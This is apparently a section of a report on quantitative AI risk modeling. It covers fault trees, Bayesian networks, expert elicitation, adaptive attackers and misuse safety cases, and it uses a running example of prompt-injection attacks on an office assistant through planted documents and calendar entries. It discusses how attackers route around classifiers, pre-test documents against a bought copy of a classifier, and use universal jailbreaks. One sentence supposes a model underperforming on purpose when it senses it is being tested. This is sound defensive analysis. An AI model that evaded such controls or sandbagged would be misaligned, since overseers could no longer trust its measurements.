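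Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, distinguish two levels of dependence. The first is between events, such as two controls missing the same attack. The second is between the analyst's uncertainties about the probabilities of those events. They found that dependence at the second level can affect the result as much as dependence at the first, and that analysts generally assume these uncertainties are independent.

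A simulation can account for shared errors by drawing them together. In each round, the firm can draw one number for how much harder real attacks are than the test attacks, and multiply all three rates by it. It should also use the same drawn values for the model and the judge on the document and calendar routes, because the model and the judge each have only one true rate against attacks of a given kind. The firm still has to estimate how much of the error is shared, but it can run the simulation under several assumptions and report how much the mean changes.

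### Intervals, fuzzy trees, bands and networks

If the firm has no basis for choosing distributions, it can enter an interval for each rate and calculate only the lowest and highest possible results. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues extend this method to probability boxes, which are upper and lower limits on an uncertain distribution, and to events with unknown dependence. They applied it to a pressure-tank fault tree from the *Fault Tree Handbook*. When they used intervals for the components and assumed independent failures, the tank's failure probability was between 30 and 41 per million, compared with between 25 and 191 per million when they assumed nothing about dependence.

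They also asked whether the tank would meet a requirement of no more than 100 failures per million. Using probability boxes for some of the components, they found that the probability of meeting it was at least 97% if the failures were independent. With no assumption about dependence, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The method accounts for what the analyst doesn't know, but the resulting range may be too wide to support a decision.

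A fuzzy fault tree adds degrees of possibility to the intervals. For example, the analyst might give a 5% miss rate a possibility of 1 and let the possibility fall in a straight line to 0 at 1.7% and 15%. The range of values with a possibility of at least α is called an alpha-cut. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* gives an algorithm that combines these ranges from the bottom of the tree to the top. If the possibilities of the other two rates also fall to 0 at a third of and three times their central values, the leak rate is 0.1% at a possibility of 1, between 0.03% and 0.8% at 0.5, and between 0.004% and 2.7% at 0.

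The lowest and highest values match the ends of the 90% range for fully shared errors, because the calculation combines high values only with high values, so errors never cancel. The algorithm requires a tree in which no event appears twice, so the firm could use it on one route at a time. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) cites applications to oil and gas pipelines and to circuit-board assembly, where analysts may have to work from judgements such as "fairly unlikely". The firm cannot multiply a possibility by the cost of a leak to get expected harm, because that calculation needs a probability.

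*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses a coarser method. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), the method places likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude and combines them with severity levels in a ten-level matrix. The suggested likelihood formula multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

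Such bands have defined limits, unlike the 1-to-5 scales in many attack trees, so an analyst can tell how much precision is lost by using them. If each band covers a factor of ten, the office assistant's 0.1% lies on the border between two of them. Halving a leak rate would move it to a lower band only about 30% of the time, assuming it was equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale. Bands are therefore better suited to a first survey of many hazards than to choosing between two classifiers.

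These methods describe ignorance about the rates but keep the fixed logic of the tree. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) criticises fault trees because the same causes always produce the same effects, so the trees cannot represent less certain relations. A Bayesian network can represent them using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table that gives each event's probability for every combination of its causes.

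Suppose 10% of planted instructions are subtle, and the network has arrows from "subtle" to each classifier's verdict. The incoming-text classifier misses 32% of subtle instructions and 2% of plain ones, or 5% overall. The action judge misses 55% of subtle instructions and 5% of plain ones, or 10% overall. If the incoming-text classifier misses an instruction, the probability that it is subtle rises from 10% to 64%, so the judge's miss rate on it rises to 37%. If the model obeys 20% of instructions of either kind, the leak rate is 0.37%, nearly four times the original estimate.

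Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, value Bayesian networks because they make assumptions about causes explicit and can be updated with new evidence. But the probability table for an event can grow exponentially with the number of causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot contain feedback loops.

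| Method | What the analyst supplies | Treatment of shared errors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | A distribution for each rate | Included only if the analyst draws the errors together | A guessed distribution can pass for knowledge |
| Intervals and probability boxes | Limits on each rate or distribution | Can allow for any dependence | The result may be too wide to use |
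| Fuzzy fault tree | A degree of possibility for each value | High values combine only with high values | Gives no expected harm |
| Order-of-magnitude bands | A band for each quantity | Left to judgement | Most improvements leave the band unchanged |
| Bayesian network | A probability for each combination of causes | Represented as a common cause | Needs many estimates |

An analyst can combine these methods, for instance by drawing the probabilities in a Bayesian network from distributions.

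### What to test next

Once the firm has a range for its leak rate, it can ask which measurement would narrow that range most. The factor of 3 for the action judge is probably too small. The judge would miss 66% of the attacks that get past the classifier, instead of 10%, if the two controls' misses were as correlated as those of Yang's LLM judges. The table therefore uses a factor of 6 for the judge and 3 for the other two rates. It assumes that the errors in these estimates are independent, and that each test confirms the current estimate for one control and reduces its uncertainty to a factor of 1.25.

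| What the firm measures | 95th percentile of the leak rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.07% |
| Incoming-text classifier | 0.83% |
| Action judge | 0.48% |

In a sensitivity analysis, the judge accounts for 57% of the variance in the logarithm of the leak rate, so measuring it helps most. But it also takes the most test documents to measure. The firm would need to plant around 50,000 documents to get about 500 transfers that followed a classifier miss. With that many documents, it could measure the leak rate of the whole system about as precisely. A smaller test is still worthwhile, because 30 such transfers, from about 3,000 documents, would cut the judge's factor from 6 to about 2.5.

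The 2019 study on belief networks compared tests of a whole system with tests that also recorded each component. After 100 observations of the top event alone, the 95% interval for its probability was 14.6 percentage points wide on average. Recording every event narrowed it only to 14.0. But the top event in that example occurred 17% of the time. In 100 tests of the office assistant, probably no leaks would occur, so the firm would learn much more by recording the result of each step.

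Importance measures quantify how much each control matters to the risk. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the top event's probability would rise if a control always failed. For an attacker who tries the document route and the calendar route once each, with independent outcomes, it is 1.9 for the incoming-text classifier and 9.9 for the judge. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the probability would fall if the control never failed. A perfect incoming-text classifier would reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.05, because the calendar route would stay open, whereas a perfect judge would eliminate the risk.

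A control can be important even when its miss rate is well known. If the firm already knew the judge's miss rate exactly, testing the judge again would not narrow the range, but improving the judge would still reduce the risk more than improving the classifier.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues developed their method at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and published it in December 2025. They wanted to estimate how much AI systems add to the harm that attackers do. The method has six steps:

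1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these values for a world without AI assistance, using historical data and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
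5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

For the fifth step, experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then revise their answers in private. They don't have to agree. For each value, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

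The analysts then fit a distribution to each three-point estimate. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a PERT distribution, a form of the Beta distribution with a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b. Its mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's best guess is 50 attackers and the fitted limits are 10 and 400, the mean is about 102, roughly double the best guess, solely because the upper range is so wide.

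In each round of the simulation, the analysts draw all the values from one expert's distributions. This preserves part of the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose one expert puts the chance of success at 10% for each of two steps and another puts it at 40%. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of 8.5% for the whole attack, while mixing them freely would give 6.25%.

Murray and colleagues simulate only uncertainty about the values. A two-level simulation would add an inner loop for chance, which draws the number of successful attacks in a year for each set of values. They left out this loop for simplicity, so their results describe average annual damage, not the range of damage possible in a single year. They also warn that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and that it omits some likely connections, such as more attackers trying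 when success becomes easier.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards.

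Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated the values for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, a full set of answers would be 50 estimates per expert in each round. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM, to answer as five different experts. A human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

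On the ransomware scenario, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If one estimator's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts by each and the damage are all 70% lower than another's, the product is 97% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would raise the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the LLM's.

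In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected annual damage. An AI that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks would increase it further. The researchers divided the credit for the increase among four factors using Shapley values, which in this model are proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which each factor grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per attack, the number of attackers would get a third of the credit and the damage per attack two-thirds. No single factor was the main cause across all the scenarios.

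Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The LLM wrote that AI tools would hinder these attackers, but the researchers traced part of the apparent reduction in risk to the LLM's greater confidence. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the estimates for a world without AI. In the PERT example, keeping the best guess of 50 attackers but narrowing the limits to 30 and 80 would cut the mean from 102 to 52.

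The researchers also tested which factor contributed most to the uncertainty, using Borgonovo's delta index. This index measures how much the distribution of total risk changes when one factor's value is known. All four factors contributed about equally, so no single measurement would settle the total risk. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they present as a starting point for disagreement about specific numbers.

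### Objections and replies

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it with others, so some of the criticism comes from people who build these models. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but much of it also applies to smaller systems.

A model that omits some of the ways harm can happen gives only a lower bound on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that a lower bound can still help a team find the main routes or compare mitigations, though it cannot show that a system is below a safety threshold. A "leak" term can represent the probability that an attack succeeds by some unlisted route, but the SaferAI models set it to zero for simplicity. For the office assistant, an unlisted route with a 1% chance of success would be ten times as dangerous as the document route. Omitting a step that the attacker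 must complete instead makes the estimated risk too high.

Adding detail to a model does not necessarily make its estimates more precise. Jackson and colleagues report doubts raised at the workshop about whether complex models are worthwhile when data are so sparse. Suppose an expert knows one step to within a factor of 3 and divides it into three smaller steps. To match the original precision, the expert must know each smaller step to within a factor of about 1.9 if the errors are independent, or about 1.4 if they are fully shared.

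Many models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and estimating all those correlations could add more uncertainty than it removes. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use fewer inputs.

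The experts may be poorly calibrated, meaning that the truth falls outside their ranges more often than they expect. In the ransomware study, the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so for some experts the width of the range had little relation to the distance from the average. Even a high correlation would not show that the group's average was right.

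SaferAI also tested its review process by altering three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. When SaferAI raised one probability from 70% to 90%, the reviewer called the estimates only "a little high". The result is weak evidence that the process works, because the reviewer knew some figures might be false.

Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well. Jackson and colleagues discuss adding skilled general forecasters or LLMs, but nobody has shown that either gives accurate estimates for these questions. Using LLMs to estimate the risks of LLMs is also partly circular, because their biases could affect the estimates. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining LLM estimates with human oversight and checking them against outside evidence.

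The hardest objection to these AI risk models is that they can't be checked against past events. Insurers can compare flood models with records of floods, but the catastrophes that the AI models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues offer several partial substitutes. One is to build several models with different assumptions and see whether they agree on the size of the risk, or at least on which mitigation helps most. Agreement is less reassuring if the models use the same experts and benchmarks, because they may then share the same errors. Another substitute is to check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when the estimates change. This can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes may still be wrong.

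Experiments on single steps provide stronger evidence. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI. Murray and colleagues plan to record their models' predictions before such studies, so that the results could contradict those predictions.

The firm with the office assistant can test its own model more easily, because it can stage the attacks. From its tree, the firm expects 1% of planted documents to lead to an attempted transfer, or ten in a test of 1,000. Suppose 40 do. With a factor of 3 uncertainty for both the classifier and the model, and independent errors, the 95th percentile of the prediction was about 47, so 40 is consistent with the firm's ranges. The firm can now replace its rough estimate of 1% with a measured rate of about 4%. If the judge still misses 10%, the estimated leak rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

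## How can the analysis represent an attacker who chooses and adapts?

The calendar is the weakest route into the office assistant. An attempt there succeeds 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a planted document. If the firm cuts the calendar success rate 100-fold, an attacker who keeps using that route has only a 0.02% chance per attempt. But an attacker who switches to documents still has a 0.1% chance, so the attacker's best chance has fallen only 20-fold, and further work on the calendar would not lower it.

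Fault-tree probabilities normally stay fixed when the defences change. That works for equipment failures, but an attacker's choice of route depends on what the firm has repaired and on what the attacker knows about those repairs. An analyst who treats that choice as a fixed probability can recommend the wrong repair.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts of terrorism have argued about this problem for years. Several methods for protecting US infrastructure score each target with one formula:

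Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the harm a successful attack causes. An estimate of the office assistant's annual losses has the same form but uses the number of attempts instead of threat.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors and relies on subjective and ambiguous inputs. It also argues that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a defence budget.

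Attempts and the chance of success become correlated whenever attackers can tell when a target is weak. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a patient attacker who strikes only when the chance of success passes a chosen level. Suppose a classifier works badly in alternate months. Attackers make 20 attempts in each bad month, when 20% succeed, and none in the good months, when none would succeed. The formula multiplies the averages, ten attempts a month and a 10% chance of success, and predicts one leak a month, but the true average is two. Now suppose a second system faces ten attempts every month, each with a 12% chance of success, and so averages 1.2 leaks a month. The formula ranks the second system as the greater risk, although the first leaks more.

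The analysis can change the threat if attackers learn its results. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker assumes that the top two are well defended and the bottom two are unlikely to work, and avoids all four, so the attacks the experts called most likely never happen. Another attacker, unsure what would work, tries whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would prove correct.

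A risk analysis can mislead even when it is kept secret. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A success would kill a million people at an undefended target. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 at one target, leaving the other undefended, or to 200,000 at each. An attacker who knows only the odds chooses B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and try A if it would not. The table shows the expected deaths calculated from their figures.

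| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can check plan B first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula leaves out. Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, because an attacker who finds that neither would work does not attack. This is true of the number of attacks but not of the harm. Without a defence, expected deaths would still be 720,000, because the only attacks avoided are ones that would have failed.

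The office assistant has a similar weakness if its incoming-text classifier is a commercial product. An attacker could buy a copy and send only documents that it lets through. If the other controls perform as before, the document route then succeeds 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the firm's log of blocked documents shows nothing unusual. Against this attacker, making the calendar 100 times harder to attack would not reduce the risk.

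### The dispute over a bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents using an event tree with 17 stages. At 12 of the stages the attackers make a choice, such as which target to attack, and experts supplied a probability for each option.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed this work and found fundamental problems, including in how it represented terrorists' behaviour. One chapter, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, explains that if scientists discovered that an agent was far more effective than they had thought, this would change the estimated consequences but not the probability that terrorists would choose it. The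 reviewers wanted the analysis to derive such probabilities from what attackers want and what they can see of the defences. They also expected every probability in the tree to change after any detected attack, so DHS would have to re-estimate its key inputs.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five of the reviewers also argue from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They suggest that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and to the use of planes as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This objection is weaker, because the total over all scenarios need not be small even when a detailed tree gives each one a small probability.

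DHS (2008) rejected the main conclusion in its reply to a draft of the review. It said that experts in risk analysis disagreed about whether to use probabilities for attackers' decisions, and that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when estimating those probabilities. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS also argued that the reviewers' alternatives amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed that attackers know which choices cause the most harm. It said that even the US government could not always predict which choices those were, so a realistic model would need data on the consequences that attackers expect, which nobody had.

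Ezell and colleagues defended the general approach in 2010. Brown and Cox quote them as saying that all probabilities are conditional on current knowledge, for terrorists as well as earthquakes, and that expected consequences are "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". On this view, an analyst can rank options without predicting what any attacker will do. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attackers have, and that omitted correlations can reverse the ranking.

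A firm can use conditional probabilities to identify which of the office assistant's routes is most dangerous under its present defences. They are less reliable for comparing repairs, because a repair changes the conditions under which the analyst estimated them. DHS's parallel analysis supports its ranking of agents under the defences of the time, but doesn't show how attackers would respond to new defences.

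### Best responses and games

Cox recommends two-level optimisation. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each option, then chooses the option for which that response does the least damage. The table applies this to four options for the office assistant. The second-to-last column assumes that attackers will keep using documents for 90% of attempts and the calendar for 10%, as they did in last year's log (invented for this example).

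| Option | Document route | Calendar route | Leak rate if the mix stays the same | Leak rate if attackers use the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% | 2% |
| Make the calendar 100 times harder | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.092% | 0.1% |
| Cut the judge's miss rate from 10% to 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.029% | 0.2% |
| Scan calendar entries and halve the judge's miss rate | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

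Against attackers who choose their best route, scanning the calendar while halving the judge's misses is the best of the three improvements, and the better judge is the worst. The better judge looks best if the analysis uses last year's mix of attacks.

DHS's objection applies here as well, since an outsider may not know that calendar entries go unscanned. But the firm does not have to predict the mix exactly. If the improvements cost the same, the better judge is preferable only while attackers use the calendar for less than about 21% of attempts, so the firm only needs to know whether the share is above or below that figure. If it has no basis for an estimate, it can use robust optimisation, which Brown and Cox recommend, by listing the mixes it considers possible and choosing the option whose highest expected loss across them is smallest.

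Parnell and colleagues describe more elaborate models. In a three-level version, the defender invests in visible defences, the attacker responds to them, and the defender then reacts using the options those investments created. For the office assistant, the defender's last move might be to suspend the assistant once alarms start to rise. In all these models, the analyst must still specify what the attacker wants and knows.

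### Measuring effort

Attackers can also give up, so how much a repair helps depends on how long they are willing to keep trying. If each attempt on the office assistant takes five minutes, an attacker going through the calendar needs about three hours for an even chance of getting a file, assuming independent attempts and no bans. After the firm makes the calendar 100 times harder to attack, the attacker switches to documents and needs about 58 hours for the same chance. An attacker who gives up after an afternoon will then probably fail, but one who keeps trying for two working weeks will probably still succeed.

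*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases a whole risk estimate on the attacker's effort. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant whose users may seek its help in causing large-scale harm. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

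The developer measures the effort needed to evade the safeguards in five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what such an attacker would ask.
2. Red teamers try to get the guarded assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.
3. The developer plots a curve for each red teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
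4. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team evaluates.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

Clymer and colleagues evaluate bans separately because real bans would leave the red team less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team estimates this penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers cannot use. The analysis then gives the hours an attacker needs, including time lost to bans, whereas the earlier model gave the probability of succeeding before a ban.

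Several features of the test favour the attacker, so the measured effort is more likely to be too low than too high. Red teamers may start with the easiest requests, and they see a score for each answer they submit. The developer pays them for success. They are also supposed to be more skilled than the average novice and to have at least the same resources.

In the example, the developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If the test updated them only on that schedule, a tester who found a jailbreak that worked on every request could finish the whole set before the next update, whereas a real attacker might benefit from only about three answers a day. The test therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

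### From hours to annual risk

The uplift model converts these curves into the expected harm per year that the assistant adds. It uses the following quantities:

- a is the number of misuse attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to spend.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one.
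- Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time with an unguarded assistant.
- E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The annual risk in each situation is the average chance of success, weighted by how long attackers persist, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift U is the difference between the risk with the guarded assistant and the risk with none:

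U = R(post) − R(none)

Experts estimate p_none and p_pre, using tests of the assistant's capabilities for the latter. The red-team results then give p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The right-hand side is an attacker's chance of success after r unobstructed requests, which take time r/Q. With safeguards, the attacker needs an additional time E(r) to reach the same point.

The paper's equation for R(none) contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none. This looks like a misprint, because the paper describes R(none) as the risk with no assistant deployed, and p_none doesn't appear in any of the printed equations. As printed, the equation makes uplift a comparison between a guarded assistant and an unguarded one. Uplift could then never be positive, because safeguards that only delay attackers can't make them more likely to succeed.

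An invented example shows how the corrected model works. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success causes $5 million of damage. Without safeguards, an attacker makes five requests a week. With safeguards, every five requests take an extra week of evasion, so the work takes twice as long. After 12 weeks, an attacker using the guarded assistant has made 30 requests and has a 3% chance of success, the same as an attacker using an unguarded assistant has after six weeks.

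| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Expected damage per year | | $0.4 million | $3.3 million | $0.95 million |

The guarded assistant adds $0.55 million a year, compared with $2.9 million for an unguarded one. The printed equation would give −$2.35 million, which wrongly implies that releasing the assistant makes the world safer.

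The average delay is not enough to calculate the risk. Suppose half of the attackers get past the safeguards immediately, while the other half take three times as long as they would without safeguards. The average delay is the same as before, but the expected damage rises to about $1.9 million, because the attackers who face no delay succeed much more often. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat E(r) as a random variable and plot a curve for each red teamer, which preserves differences that a single average would lose.

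The shape of the curve matters too. If an attacker needs eight weeks to find a universal jailbreak and no further time after that, expected damage is about $0.98 million, close to the $0.95 million for a steady delay. But once someone publishes the jailbreak, other attackers can skip the eight weeks. It is harder for one attacker to save others time when the delay applies to every request.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

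In the safety case, the developer agrees not to release the assistant if its estimated risk exceeds a limit. After release, the red team keeps searching, including on social media and black markets, and the developer updates the estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on the paper, describes the result as a continuous signal of risk.

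Clymer and colleagues checked whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating a deployment in which attackers start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The estimated risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A developer who responds within a month of noticing the problem would therefore have about two months to notice it.

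The three-month delay comes from a simulation with example parameters, so it is not a finding about real systems. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The delay depends heavily on how close the risk was to the limit beforehand. In the invented example, a complete failure of the safeguards would eventually raise the uplift from $0.55 million to $2.9 million a year. The uplift would cross a limit of $0.6 million early in that rise but would never reach a limit of $3 million.

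The paper's pseudo-code for the simulation also appears to contain an error. When the jailbreak arrives, the code finds the point on the unguarded curve that matches the attacker's progress so far and moves forward from there. That curve gives the total chance of success, which already includes the earlier progress, but the code adds that progress again. An attacker who had reached a 3% chance would jump to 6% when the jailbreak arrived. If the published plot came from the same code, it overstates the risk after the jailbreak, and the true delay for those parameters would be longer than three months.

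Other assumptions make the delay look longer than it might be. The simulation keeps the number of attempts constant, but news of a working jailbreak could attract more attackers. Restricting access also cannot take back answers that attackers have already received, and not every developer can restrict access. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a developer can update or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model because people download it and run it themselves.

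### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that attempts are independent. Calculating expected damage doesn't require independence, because an average success rate of 1.9% over ten attempts a year gives 0.19 expected successes whether or not they cluster. But if one attacker shares a jailbreak, everyone else's chance of success rises, so 1.9% is too low. Successes might then cluster, with none in most years and several in a single bad year, which a developer that looked only at the expected value would not see.

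In the model, safeguards reduce risk only by making attacks take longer. Identity checks and reports to the police may also deter people who have plenty of time but fear arrest. Automation reduces the time an attacker needs. If a program sent one document a second to the office assistant, the 690 or so attempts needed for an even chance of a leak would take under 12 minutes instead of 58 hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money rather than time. It estimates the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, and gives a statistical lower bound on that cost for models where the search found none. An expert who searches more selectively might pay less.

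The model also fixes the number of attempts and the damage from each success, so the assistant can affect only the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls an increase in that chance efficacy uplift, and distinguishes it from volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). If the guarded assistant in the invented example also doubled the number of attempts, it would add $1.5 million a year instead of $0.55 million.

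The argument also depends on harm happening slowly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would be useless if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. The office assistant can send a file in seconds. The firm could still measure how many hours an attacker needs, but by the time it noticed a sudden fall in that number, the assistant might already have sent files out.

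The requests in the test have to represent those that real attackers would make, which is difficult when there are many ways to cause the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy to get help with, reasoning that someone who fails at those will probably fail at the others. The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. But if ten of the 30 requests in the invented example provided most of the benefit, an attacker could make only those and spend two weeks on evasion instead of six. The model would then underestimate the risk.

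Attackers can also switch routes by no longer using the assistant. The equations assume that they continue however long evasion takes, so very strong safeguards could make p_post lower than p_none and the uplift negative. A real attacker would turn to other tools, so the analyst should never set p_post below p_none.

Those other tools may include a different AI. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures uplift relative to a weaker model that complies with harmful requests, rather than to having no AI. If such a model already gave the attackers in the example an average success rate of 1.5%, the guarded assistant would add only $0.2 million a year in expected damage. The total would still be $0.95 million, so low uplift would not mean low overall risk.

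### Later evidence on the inputs

Later work gives reasons for caution about the numbers that go into such a model. A November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that AI models change so quickly that it is hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work.

The success curve for an unguarded assistant is at least as uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the evidence on biological threats as ambiguous and uneven. AI systems help people much more with information than with carrying out a whole project, where the measured effect is small, uncertain and not always larger for newer models. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which would make the estimate of p_pre too low. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should routinely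 measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. These measurements would provide direct evidence about the gap between p_pre and p_none, but not about how many people will try or how long they will persist.

A developer also needs a numerical limit to compare with the estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. A developer using such a threshold could estimate an uplift of $0.55 million a year and still not know whether it had to act.

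## How do the results decide which controls to deploy?

The firm can reduce the office assistant's leaks by moving a classifier's threshold, adding a layer, replacing a learned judgement with a fixed restriction, or limiting the damage a miss can do. Each change costs money or makes the assistant less useful. To compare them, the firm has to express leaks and false alarms in the same unit.

### Choosing a threshold

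The expected cost of running a classifier at a given threshold is:

Expected cost = (attacks × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (legitimate inputs × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

The best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose a leak costs the firm $200,000. An instruction that gets past the incoming-text classifier causes a leak 2% of the time, so a missed instruction costs $4,000 on average. Blocking an ordinary document costs $5 of an employee's time. The table applies these costs to the three thresholds from the first section, with 10,000 ordinary documents a week.

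| Threshold | Cost of misses, ten attacks a week | Cost of false alarms | Total, ten attacks a week | Total, one attack every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $800 | $3,000 | $3,800 | $3,020 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 | $550 |
| 0.8 | $6,800 | $50 | $6,850 | $220 |

A threshold of 0.5 is cheapest when attacks are frequent, and 0.8 is cheapest when they are rare. The two cost the same at about one attack a week, so the firm only has to judge whether it faces more or fewer than that.

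For a single document, the same rule says to block it if the probability that it is an attack exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

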